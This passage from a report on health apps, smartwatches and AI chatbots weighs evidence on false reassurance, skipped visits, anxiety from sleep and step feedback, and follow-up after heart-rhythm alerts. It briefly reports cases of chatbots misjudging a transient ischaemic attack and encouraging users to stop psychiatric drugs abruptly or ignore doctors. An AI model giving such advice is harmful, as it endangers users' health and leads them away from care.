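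Most of the participants with hypertension already knew they had it. Healio (2016) reports that 91% of them were taking medication. A falsely normal reading suggests to such patients that their tablets are working, so they might skip doses or put off an appointment at which a doctor would have raised the dose. The study measured accuracy at a single visit, so it doesn't show whether anyone did this. The participants also may not have been typical of the app's buyers.

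The company's chief executive, Ryan Archdeacon, told reporters that the app was not a medical device and was not designed to measure pressures above 158/99 (Lincoln Daily News). That limit doesn't explain the result, since a reading of 158 would still have counted as high. KQED's *Researchers find blood pressure app highly inaccurate* reports that the company also called the study's method faulty and that Plante defended it.

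In 2018, Plante's team published a follow-up on why such an inaccurate app had been so popular. Participants guessed their blood pressure, measured it with the app and answered questions about the experience. Most enjoyed using the app, but those whose reading was higher than their guess were less likely to enjoy it than those whose reading was close to their guess. The researchers suggested that false reassurance may have helped the app get good reviews and sell. If so, customer ratings are a bad way to find accurate health apps, because correcting the error would have disappointed some users.

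The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with the company and Archdeacon in December 2016, more than a year after the app went off sale. It had accused them of falsely claiming that the app was as accurate as a blood pressure cuff, and said Archdeacon had posted a five-star review without disclosing his connection. The settlement barred them from making such claims without evidence and included a judgment of about $596,000, which the agency suspended because they could not pay.

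Watches and wristbands now offer blood pressure features, often more cautious ones than Instant Blood Pressure. Some bands display a number after calibration with a cuff. Apple's feature doesn't display a number, and Google's shows a monthly trend that the company says is not for screening. An Apple Watch owner with undiagnosed hypertension may get no warning, but at least the watch doesn't display a normal reading. Products that show a falsely normal number remain more dangerous, above all the watches that claim to measure glucose without piercing the skin.

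### The visits that AI users skipped

The most direct evidence on skipped care is a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of AI output, and they project that this represents 14 million American adults.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asked whether information or advice from AI had, at any point in the past 30 days, kept people from visiting a provider they "otherwise would have seen". The survey covered 5,660 adults, but only the 2,407 who had recently used AI for health information answered this question. Of those, 14%, or roughly 340 people, said it had.

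The Philadelphia Inquirer applied the 14% figure for skipped visits to the one in four Americans who use AI for healthcare information. That is about 66 million adults, and 14% of them is only 9 million. The larger projection uses a broader group, recent users. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* shows that 23% of all adults had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days, compared with 58% of recent users. Dividing 23 by 58 puts recent users at about 40% of adults, or 106 million people, and 14% of them is close to 15 million, or about one in 18 adults. This group is probably larger because the survey also listed nutrition and exercise, which many people wouldn't think of as healthcare.

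West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". This figure is probably the share who answered "no" to the same question. If so, it includes people who had no reason to see a doctor that month, so it doesn't show that 84% of users checked AI's advice with a professional.

Few of these people relied on a wearable. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 61% of recent users had used a general chatbot and 17% a wearable with AI insights. The 14% figure may be higher or lower among wearable users.

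The survey also suggests that people can act on an output without strongly trusting it. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so at least 10 of the 14 percentage points came from people who didn't. Some may have trusted it moderately. Others may have wanted a reason to avoid the cost or trouble of a visit, and for them "probably nothing serious" would have been enough. Among recent users, 27% said they used AI because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 21% because they had no time to make an appointment.

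Skipping a visit isn't necessarily harmful. A person with a cold who learns that antibiotics won't help saves time and money by staying home. The survey didn't establish what the visits were for, whether people went later, or whether their condition got worse. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without AI, and someone already inclined to stay home may credit the chatbot with the decision.

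KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about physical health never followed up with a provider, but this is even weaker evidence, since many of them had no need to. Healthcare Dive's brief on the poll reports that younger adults were less likely to follow up, which may be reasonable because they tend to have fewer serious illnesses.

### Missed symptoms and changed medication

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient whose diagnosis was delayed because he relied on ChatGPT's wrong assessment of his symptoms. He was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke, and the delay put him in danger. A case report shows that this harm can happen, but not how often.

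Liu and Liu cite case reports of chatbots that encouraged users to stop psychiatric drugs abruptly or to disregard professional advice. Stopping such drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal or relapse. The reports don't show how many users followed the chatbots' advice.

The randomised evidence doesn't point to widespread harm, although it is indirect. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users chose a course of action about as well as the control group, so the study doesn't suggest that they would have been safer using search engines. But the study used written scenarios, which can't capture how a reassuring answer affects someone who is frightened and hoping to avoid hospital.

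There is even less direct evidence on whether wearables lead people to skip screening or ignore symptoms, and comparing users with non-users won't easily provide it. *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices* (Olsen, 2026) reports that device owners are healthier and wealthier than average, and wealthier people can more easily afford check-ups. Suppose 80% of owners would have had a blood pressure check without a watch, and false reassurance reduces this to 75%. If 65% of non-owners have one, a simple comparison will make the watch appear to encourage checks.

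### When an output brings someone to a doctor

Supporters of these products can point to people who sought care because of them. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 22% said AI had helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. Only 11% said it had given them advice they thought unsafe. The internist Aliasgar Chittalia told Berg that patients motivated by their wearable data tend to make changes in their lives.

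These self-reports probably make AI look better than it is. People notice when a chatbot sends them to a doctor who finds something, but people who were falsely reassured don't know it, so they can't report it. Patients also can't easily tell whether a test they avoided was unnecessary. Still, some of the 22% are likely to be right, and a fair estimate of harm has to subtract the benefit to them.

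The argument is strongest for people who would not have seen a doctor anyway, because a chatbot can't displace a visit they were never going to make. In the survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those on $180,000 or more. CBS News' *1 in 3 Americans say they skip medical care because of costs* (December 2026) shows how common the problem is. A chatbot might persuade someone that their chest pain is worth the bill, but it could also talk them out of an emergency visit they would have made despite the cost. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who may have nobody to correct a mistake.

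For an alert, it is possible to calculate how common false reassurance would have to be to cancel out the benefit. Let *a* be the share of correctly alerted people who get a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, and *b* the share of people with hypertension but no alert who miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have had. The feature increases the total number of diagnoses if

sensitivity × a > (1 − sensitivity) × b

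At Apple's sensitivity of 41.2%, the feature does more good than harm by this measure as long as *b* stays below 0.70 × *a*. If alerts lead to a new diagnosis for 30% of the people who correctly receive them, the feature would do net harm only if more than 21% of the people it misses lost out on a diagnosis because they received no alert. That seems unlikely, because the watch never reports that a user's blood pressure is normal.

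The limit on *b* would have been much lower for Instant Blood Pressure. Its sensitivity in Plante's study was 22.5%, so *b* would have had to stay below 0.29 × *a*, or about 9% in the same example. The app also showed a normal reading to the people it missed, which probably made *b* higher. This comparison is rough because most of Plante's participants with hypertension already had a diagnosis, and it leaves out the harm from false alarms. But it explains why a product that misses most cases can still be useful if it gives those people no result, but may not be if it tells them they are normal.

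### A trial of the net effect

Nobody has good estimates of *a* and *b*, but a randomised trial could provide them. Researchers would give the same watch to several thousand adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. The software would run on every watch but send alerts to only half of the volunteers, chosen at random. For the other half, it would record when it would have sent an alert, without telling them.

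The secret record allows a fair comparison between similar people in each group. Among volunteers whose watch detected a problem, the difference in diagnoses between the groups would show how many the alerts caused. Among those whose watch detected nothing, the difference in cuff checks would show whether having a feature that seemed to be monitoring them made people less likely to get checked. Both groups would need to know what the feature does and which group they were in. Otherwise, people whose alerts were turned off might also be reassured when none appeared.

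A study of whether reassuring outputs delay care should count cuff checks, diagnoses, prescriptions and missed appointments for at least a year, using both medical records and questionnaires. The researchers should also measure every participant's blood pressure with a cuff, but only at the end, because measuring it at the start would reveal who had hypertension and the researchers would have to tell them.

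Such a trial would be large but feasible. Suppose 60% of people with missed hypertension would normally have a cuff check within the year, and false reassurance lowers this to 54%. The trial would need about 1,060 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Since the watch misses hypertension in about 173 of every 1,000 users, the trial would have to enroll about 6,100 volunteers per group, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a difference in strokes would take far more people and several more years.

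A trial of chatbots would need a different design, because there is no single alert to switch off. Researchers could randomly offer some people a health chatbot and leave others to their usual sources, then record every new symptom and what each person did about it. Doctors who didn't know which group a person was in would judge from the medical records whether that person sought care too late, too early or at the right time. The trial could count harmful delays separately from visits that people were right to skip, which the 14% figure in the West Health-Gallup survey does not do.

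## Anxiety, repeated checking and changed behaviour

A worrying output can harm healthy people by making them anxious, spoiling their day or leading them to check the device repeatedly. Some of the causal evidence is stronger here than for skipped care, because researchers have deliberately given people false results in experiments.

### How checking feeds itself

Suppose a man feels his heart flutter and uses his watch to take an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal. The watch displays "inconclusive". The likely reason is movement, poor skin contact or a heart rate outside the range the software can classify, but he thinks it means something is wrong. He pays more attention to his chest and notices extra beats he would normally have missed, so he takes another ECG. This one is normal, and he feels better. He learns that checking brings relief, so he checks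 sooner at the next flutter.

Anxiety can also change the next reading. Jonathan Martin, a psychiatrist whom Berg interviewed, explains that people with atrial fibrillation who worry about an alert may raise their heart rate, which could set off or prolong an irregular rhythm. He sees a similar pattern in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, who panic over a falling oxygen reading and then find it harder to breathe. Someone who lies awake worrying about yesterday's sleep score will probably get a worse one tomorrow. In all these cases, the sensor may be accurately measuring a real change in the body that the previous output helped cause.

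Frequent checking also produces more unclear results because there are more readings. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, 85 people recorded watch ECGs for up to a year after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The software could not classify about 13% of roughly 20,000 recordings. That share was 34% for recordings that participants had marked as accompanying symptoms, when they most wanted an answer. Participants took another ECG on the same day after 89% of the unclassified recordings, and the repeat gave a clear result about 69% of the time.

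Repeating an unclear reading once is sensible, especially for patients in a trial of ECG monitoring. But if 13% of recordings are unclear, someone who takes one a month will get one or two unclear results a year, while someone who takes three a day will get about 140.

Even a normal result can frighten a user who tries to interpret it without training. Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh (2023), in *The electrocardiogram on the wrist*, describe a 27-year-old man in Switzerland with no known illness who needed an emergency consultation for chest pain and panic. He had read too much into unremarkable ECGs from his smartwatch.

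A chatbot could prolong the cycle by offering reassurance at any hour. An anxious user whose heart grades varied as much as Fowler's might keep asking until they got a good grade, then ask again because they were still worried about the earlier ones.

### Experiments with false sleep scores

To test whether a sleep score itself affects people, researchers can assign scores at random, so that the scores don't depend on how people actually slept. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) told 50 American students that a new technique could measure how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The students wore electrodes and watched an experimenter calculate the result on a fake spreadsheet. The experimenter told some that they had spent a below-average 16.2% of the night in REM sleep, and the others that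 they had spent an above-average 28.7%.

The students then took a stressful arithmetic test in which they heard a new digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add it to the one before. Those with the bad result averaged 22.1 correct answers out of 50, compared with 34.8 for those with the good result. How deeply the students felt they had slept did not predict their scores.

The experimenter knew which result each student had received and may have influenced the test without meaning to. In a second experiment with 114 students, 56 of whom received a false result, someone unaware of the hypothesis gave the tests. The gap on the arithmetic test halved, to 26.2 against 32.2, but was still statistically significant. Students with the good result also thought of more words beginning with given letters, 51.0 against 43.9. The groups did not differ significantly in matching symbols to numbers or recalling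 strings of digits. The smaller effect is more believable, though these students had just sat through a persuasive lesson on how poor sleep harms performance.

Gavriloff and colleagues came closer to real use in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018). They gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that appeared to measure sleep. When they got up the next morning, the watch displayed randomly assigned feedback, positive for 31 and negative for 32. By evening, the negative-feedback group felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more sleepy and fatigued (by 0.55) than the positive-feedback group.

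However, the groups did not differ significantly in a test of reaction speed or in how strongly sleep-related material drew their attention. Mood and alertness improved more by noon in people who received positive feedback, and the experiment had no group without feedback. Some of the evening difference may therefore be a benefit of positive feedback rather than harm from negative feedback, and a product that shows both good and bad scores could have both effects.

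Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested how people who slept well responded to made-up sleep scores. They asked 54 healthy adults to keep a sleep diary for a week, then emailed each of them a score of either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one. Over the next week, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, in how active their minds were before sleep, or in the sleep they recorded in their diaries.

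This doesn't contradict the insomnia experiment, because Robson and colleagues did not measure daytime fatigue. They also sent only one score, whereas a tracker whose model consistently mistakes deep sleep for light sleep will deliver a bad score every morning. The pilot was too small to rule out modest effects, but it suggests that a single bad score usually has little effect on a healthy sleeper.

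### The pursuit of perfect sleep

Kelly Baron and colleagues coined the term "orthosomnia" in 2017 for patients who became preoccupied with improving the sleep their trackers recorded. One of the three patients they described was not reassured by a laboratory recording that showed deep sleep, because her Fitbit indicated that she slept badly. The researchers warned that patients were spending excessive time in bed to raise their recorded sleep time, which can make insomnia worse.

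Staying in bed longer in response to a disappointing sleep score can lower sleep efficiency, which is time asleep divided by time in bed. Someone who sleeps for 7 hours during 7.5 hours in bed has an efficiency of 93%. If they stay in bed for 9 hours and gain only 10 minutes of sleep, their efficiency falls to 80%. Their time awake in bed also rises from 30 minutes to nearly two hours, which leaves them more time to think about the score.

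In *Orthosomnia*, Pham (2026) connects the condition to a theory of insomnia in which sleep normally comes automatically, and attention, intention and effort interfere with it. Orthosomnia is not an established diagnosis, and Pham suggests it may be part of a broader pattern of perfectionism and rigid behaviour that doesn't depend on owning a wearable.

Estimates of orthosomnia's prevalence therefore depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* reports a 2024 survey of 523 people. The researchers counted someone as a case if they owned a wearable sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety and scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. The strictest cut-off gave a prevalence of 3.0%, the middle one 8.6% and the most lenient 14.0%. Only 176 participants regularly used a tracker, so these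 figures correspond to roughly 9%, 26% and 41% of users.

This definition doesn't require the tracker to have caused the worry. Someone who has slept badly for twenty years and bought a sleep-tracking ring last month to find out why would meet it. A comparison with people who don't own trackers would help, because only a higher rate of combined insomnia and worry among owners would suggest that the devices are a cause.

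*Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time*, a study of runners in the 2016 London Marathon, found that those who used sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. Orthosomnia could explain this, as could inaccurate feedback from the trackers of the time. Runners who already slept badly may also have been more likely to buy a tracker.

*Night Watch* reports a 2026 survey of 103 older tracker users, in which 54% disagreed that tracking caused them stress or anxiety and 76% agreed that it encouraged healthier sleep habits. But people who find a tracker distressing may stop wearing it, which would leave them out of a survey of current users.

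Accurate feedback can calm people with insomnia, who often underestimate how much they sleep. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people with insomnia became less anxious about sleep after a movement sensor showed that they fell asleep faster than they thought. In a 2023 randomised trial, *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, insomnia became less severe among people who received sleep data with individual help interpreting it than among those who received general education about sleep. A score without an explanation may not have the same effect.

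Software may be able to supply some of that explanation. In a pilot trial published in October 2026, *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback*, researchers gave female high-school footballers advice each morning based on the previous night's wearable data. Sleep efficiency changed more favourably among players who received the advice. The researchers call the result preliminary and did not measure whether players followed the suggestions.

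### Heart patients who watch their rhythm

Lindsey Rosman, a cardiac psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues described an extreme case of checking in 2020. A 70-year-old woman whose atrial fibrillation came and went had taken 916 ECGs with her smartwatch in one year, or two or three a day. In the trial of watch ECGs after treatment, the median participant took 269 if their atrial fibrillation returned and 188 if it didn't. A quarter of those whose condition returned took more than 519, so heavy use alone doesn't show that someone is anxious. The woman's doctors were concerned because she took the watch's notifications as signs that her heart was getting worse, and she received psychological therapy for health anxiety.

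Rosman's team studied 172 patients with atrial fibrillation, whose average age was 73, to find out whether wearable users were generally more anxious. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024) compares the 83 who used a wearable with similar patients who didn't. The users reported monitoring their symptoms more, being more preoccupied with them, and having more concerns about their treatment. About 45% checked their heart rate or took an ECG every day, according to TechTarget. One in five felt anxious after irregular-rhythm notifications, and about 15% felt anxious, scared or concerned after alerts for a high or low heart rate.

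Other results were more favourable. Healio's *In patients with AF, those with wearables use health care resources more* (2024) notes that total scores on a questionnaire about heart-related anxiety did not differ between the groups, and that most users said their device helped them feel safe. The higher rate of monitoring is hard to interpret, because someone who wears a watch to track a heart condition will report more monitoring whether or not it distresses them.

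The study could not show that wearables increase anxiety, because patients chose for themselves whether to use one. The researchers matched users and non-users on age, sex, socioeconomic status, stroke risk and the pattern and treatment of their atrial fibrillation, but not on how anxious they had been before the users got their devices. UNC School of Medicine's press release, *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety*, nevertheless states that the study shows wearables "can significantly amplify anxiety".

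This omission could explain the whole difference. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* reports that 37% of 409 surveyed Swedish patients were preoccupied with their symptoms. Suppose that 65% of preoccupied patients buy a watch and 40% of the others do. Then 49% of watch owners would be preoccupied, compared with 26% of non-owners, even if the watch had no effect on anybody.

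Differences in illness can also confound the comparison, because patients with more frequent or more frightening episodes have more reason both to worry and to buy a monitor. Matching on broad categories of atrial fibrillation may not remove these differences. The one-in-five figure for anxiety after a notification has no comparison group, and some of those notifications were presumably correct. Rosman and her colleagues call for randomised studies.

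Paul, Tran and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 110 people who had survived a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack to 30 days with or without a watch that monitored them for atrial fibrillation (*Anxiety, patient activation, and quality of life among stroke survivors prescribed smartwatches*). Anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21, rose by 1.41 points more in the watch group after adjustment for other differences. This adjusted difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), although the unadjusted one was.

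Paul and colleagues conclude that prescribing smartwatches does not adversely affect anxiety, but their data are not strong enough to support this. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 3.0 points. Five points separate one level of severity from the next on this scale, so a large average increase is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Most participants had used the watch during an earlier two-week phase of the trial, so many in the control group were not new to monitoring.

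Only six people in the watch group received an alert, and removing them from the analysis made no significant difference, so the trial tested the effect of being monitored more than that of receiving an alert. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, which analyses the earlier two-week phase, links false alerts to lower perceived physical well-being and less confidence in managing symptoms. However, false alerts were not randomly assigned, and people with other heartbeat irregularities may be more prone to both false alerts and poor health.

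### Steps, calories and eating

Activity trackers are better suited to experiments, because researchers can easily change the number on the screen. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, gave Apple Watches to adults who had little experience of tracking, and analysed data from 162 of them. For the first week, the watches displayed no step count. For the next four weeks, some participants saw accurate counts, some saw counts 40% too low and others saw counts 40% too high. A fourth group saw accurate counts and also received a short online lesson. Participants did not know there were different groups.

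| Average change from the start | Accurate count | 40% too low | 40% too high | Accurate count and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (scale of 1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Self-esteem (scale of 1–5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Average blood pressure during a heartbeat (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
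| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 | +166 |

People who saw low counts did worse on mental health, self-esteem, heart rate and blood pressure than those who saw accurate counts. They also reported eating more high-fat food and less fruit and vegetables. The discouraging counts did not lead them to walk more, so there was no gain in activity to offset these harms.

The physical effects are less convincing than the psychological ones. Heart rate rose almost as much in people who saw inflated counts, which would be unexpected if discouragement were the cause. More than half of the blood pressure difference came from an unexplained fall in the group with accurate counts. Zahrt and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and did not correct for the many outcomes they tested, some of which would probably look significant by chance.

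Accurate counts appeared to help. Participants came to see their activity as healthier, and their mental health improved, although the study had no group without counts to show whether it would have improved anyway. Their self-reported physical functioning got slightly worse.

The study measured diet but not disordered eating, which includes severe restriction, bingeing, purging and compulsive exercise. For someone prone to these behaviours, a calorie target can become a limit they must never exceed, and exercise can become a way to earn food. Errors in calorie estimates increase the risk. If a watch overstates the calories burned during exercise, a user who eats more to replace them may gain weight and respond with stricter limits. If it understates them, a user who relies on the estimate to decide how much to eat may eat too little.

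Surveys have found a link between calorie tracking and disordered eating. Simpson and Mazzeo (2017) surveyed 493 American college students and found that those who tracked calories had more concerns about eating and restricted their diet more. Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (2017) asked 105 people with eating disorders about MyFitnessPal, a popular calorie-counting app. About three-quarters had used it, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. Their reports deserve attention because they know how they used the app. But eating disorders often involve counting calories, so many patients would seek out such an app whether or not it made them worse.

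Randomised trials have not found the same harm. Hahn and colleagues (2021) assigned 200 undergraduate women to use MyFitnessPal for about a month or to carry on as normal. The app had no significant effect on eating-disorder symptoms, anxiety or depression. Jospe and colleagues (2018) assigned 250 adults seeking treatment for obesity to different kinds of self-monitoring or to none, and found no increase in disordered eating.

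The surveys and the trials could both be right. Hahn's team recruited women at low risk of an eating disorder, for ethical reasons, so the trial cannot show what calorie counting does to someone who is already restricting food. The trial is good evidence that a month of tracking is safe for most low-risk young women, but it does not support recommending an app to a person recovering from anorexia.

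### Average benefits and vulnerable users

The average user probably gains something from a tracker. Ferguson and colleagues (2022) combined 39 earlier reviews and found that activity trackers led people to walk about 1,800 more steps a day and lose about a kilogram. Effects on quality of life were small and often not significant. Zahrt and colleagues note that trackers look less effective when researchers compare them with other ways of encouraging exercise rather than with no help.

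People with chronic illness may value wearables for helping them manage their condition. Kaplan and colleagues cite a survey of wearable users with long COVID or chronic fatigue syndrome, who often have to avoid overexertion. Of these users, 94% said their device helped them understand how much energy they could spend in a day, and 85% felt more in control of their symptoms. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients felt safer after normal watch ECG results and more anxious after abnormal ones, so the same feature can help or distress the same person at different times.

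A few people can be seriously harmed without any change in the average. If a watch raised anxiety by five points in 5% of users, lowered it by one point in 25% and did not change it in the rest, the average change would be zero. At that rate, only two or three of the 54 people in the stroke trial's watch group would have been badly affected. Harm to so few people is even easier to miss because trials rarely record adverse effects well.

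Martin told Berg that he doesn't often see anxiety or over-reliance caused by wearables, and that when he does, the patient is usually prone to anxiety, obsessional thoughts or perfectionism. The experiments partly fit this impression, since false feedback affected people with insomnia while a bad score did not measurably disturb healthy sleepers. People with atrial fibrillation also seem vulnerable, because they have a real condition to monitor and symptoms that come and go. In the Swedish survey, preoccupation with symptoms was much more common among women (59%) than men (23%). A trial would still need to enrol both vulnerable and less vulnerable people to confirm that the same output affects them differently.

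The lesson in Zahrt's experiment is one of the few changes researchers have tested against an ordinary display. It consisted of three videos of three to five minutes each about how beliefs affect health, followed by exercises in which participants counted housework and other everyday effort as beneficial activity. Participants who received the lesson along with accurate step counts viewed their activity as healthier and reported better physical functioning than those who saw only the step counts. Their mental health improved by about the same amount, and they did not walk significantly more. An app could easily include a similar lesson, although it should not persuade inactive users that they already do enough.

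Clinicians recommend simpler changes based on experience rather than trials. Martin suggests lowering a device's standard goals, limiting notifications, and giving up the device if a person becomes preoccupied with it. In UNC Health's *Heart Condition?*, Rosman tells heart patients that some heart-rate alerts become less useful after a diagnosis. Switching off an alert is risky if the patient needs it, so that decision is best made with a doctor. Hiding a sleep score is much less risky. Companies could test it by randomly assigning consenting users to see their scores every morning, once a week or not at all, then comparing their anxiety, fatigue and sleep.

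## Medical follow-up after a heart-rhythm alert

In atrial fibrillation, disordered electrical signals make the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting properly, which makes the pulse irregular. Blood can pool in those chambers and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, prevent about two-thirds of strokes in patients diagnosed in the usual way, but they also cause bleeding. Many episodes of atrial fibrillation come and go without symptoms, so a watch may catch some that a doctor would miss.

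### Irregular-pulse alerts and watch ECGs

An irregular-pulse alert comes from the optical sensor, which checks in the background for uneven gaps between pulse waves. Atrial fibrillation can cause uneven gaps, but so can harmless extra heartbeats. To record a watch ECG, the wearer touches the watch with the other hand for 30 seconds. The ECG is better evidence of atrial fibrillation than the alert, but it covers only those 30 seconds.

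*Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* describes a simulation of Apple's alert in which the software checked one minute of pulse every two hours. If it found atrial fibrillation, it checked every 15 minutes and sent an alert if three of five further checks also found it. On that schedule, an hour-long episode would trigger an alert only about one time in eight, because the first check would have to fall within the episode's first 15 minutes. A three-hour episode would always trigger one, provided the watch could read the pulse each time. This fits the trial results in Uhe (2026), *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*. In that trial of two watches in people with a recent stroke, sensitivity depended largely on how long episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

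Apple's internal tests of its ECG software found a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3%, according to *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*. In a study described in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, sensitivity was 94.6% when patients could repeat an inconclusive recording, but fell to 66.2% when researchers counted unclassifiable recordings as errors. The software could not classify 27.9% of first recordings. Doctors who read the tracings themselves reduced that share to 1.6%, so an "inconclusive" ECG is often worth showing to a doctor.

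To confirm atrial fibrillation, a doctor must review either a standard 12-lead ECG, which uses electrodes on the chest and limbs, or a single-lead tracing of at least 30 seconds (*Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*). A clear watch ECG may therefore be enough for a diagnosis, but an optical alert is not. If the episode has ended by the appointment, the 12-lead ECG may be normal and the doctor may order a portable monitor. This can also miss the episodes; in *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, Tudor, Tupu and colleagues (2026) put the diagnostic yield of a 24- to 48-hour monitor at only 15–39% for rhythm problems that come and go.

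### Two figures from the Apple Heart Study

The first large test of these alerts was the Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded and ran with Stanford University. MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019) reports that 2,161 of the 419,297 participants (0.52%) received a notification over 117 days of monitoring. The researchers posted ECG patches to participants who followed up with the study after an alert, and 34% of the 450 patches they analysed showed atrial fibrillation. The study also reported a predictive value of 0.84.

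The 34% is lower than the 0.84 partly because participants put on the patch about two weeks after the alert, on average, and wore it for no more than a week. Someone with one episode a month could easily have had a correct alert and a normal patch recording. The 0.84 comes from the 86 people who received another notification while wearing the patch, 72 of whom had atrial fibrillation on the patch recording at the same time.

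The higher figure is good evidence that the alert usually detects atrial fibrillation. But it comes from people whose irregular rhythm returned within days, so it may overstate the chance that a first alert is correct, while the 34% figure probably understates that chance. Only about a fifth of the people notified provided a patch that the researchers could analyse, and they may have differed from the rest.

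Loss to follow-up also affected the Huawei Heart Study in China. Its devices flagged 424 of roughly 187,000 users. Chauhan and colleagues report that 262 of those flagged had follow-up, which confirmed atrial fibrillation in 227 (87%). That percentage excludes the other 162 flagged users.

### Visits, tests and costs

Among Apple Heart Study participants who received a notification and returned a survey 90 days later, 57% had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. In a 2020 review of medical records, Kirk Wyatt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic found 264 patients whose notes mentioned an abnormal pulse detected by an Apple Watch. About 60% had a 12-lead ECG, 29% wore a portable monitor and 24% had a chest X-ray. Doctors made a clinically actionable heart diagnosis in 30 patients, or 11.4%.

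This doesn't mean that 89% of alerts were false. The notes explicitly mentioned an alert for only 41 patients, six of whom received an actionable diagnosis. Others may have noticed a worrying number on the screen. Fifty-eight patients already had atrial fibrillation, so confirming it might not have counted as a new finding. The review also covered a single health system in the early months of the feature, relied on what doctors wrote down, and had no comparison group to show which tests patients would have had anyway.

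One test can lead to another. Suppose a 38-year-old woman has a normal ECG after an alert, and a two-week monitor then shows frequent extra beats but no atrial fibrillation. Her doctor orders an ultrasound scan of the heart, which shows a slightly leaky valve, and a cardiologist suggests another scan next year. The leak is an incidental finding, meaning one the doctors weren't looking for. Such findings occasionally matter a great deal, but a mild leak is common and usually harmless. Each decision was reasonable, but she now has a diagnosis and several bills, and the tests haven't led to any treatment that helps her.

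Little research has measured what these sequences cost. Chauhan and colleagues examined 22 heart wearables and found cost-effectiveness research for only one, a monitoring service from Philips. Wanyi Chen and colleagues (2022) used a computer model to estimate the effect of screening Americans aged 65 and over with wearables. Their preferred strategy used an optical alert, then a watch ECG, then a patch, and cost about $58,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). Across the wearable strategies, the model predicted 20 to 23 fewer strokes and 20 to 44 more major bleeds per 100,000 people a year. These estimates don't apply to a 38-year-old, whose risk of stroke is much lower.

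The number of users could also overwhelm clinics. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion smartwatches have optical sensors. If 0.5% of their owners received an alert and each wore a patch for two weeks, the patches would produce 35 million days of recordings to analyse.

### The EQUAL and Heartline trials

The best randomised evidence that a watch increases diagnoses of atrial fibrillation comes from the Dutch EQUAL trial. Van Steijn, Blommestijn, Blok and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, assigned 437 people aged 65 and over to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. All had a raised risk of stroke according to CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score based on age, sex and conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and previous stroke. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation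 in 21 of 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of 218 without one (2.3%), which amounts to one extra diagnosis for every 14 people monitored.

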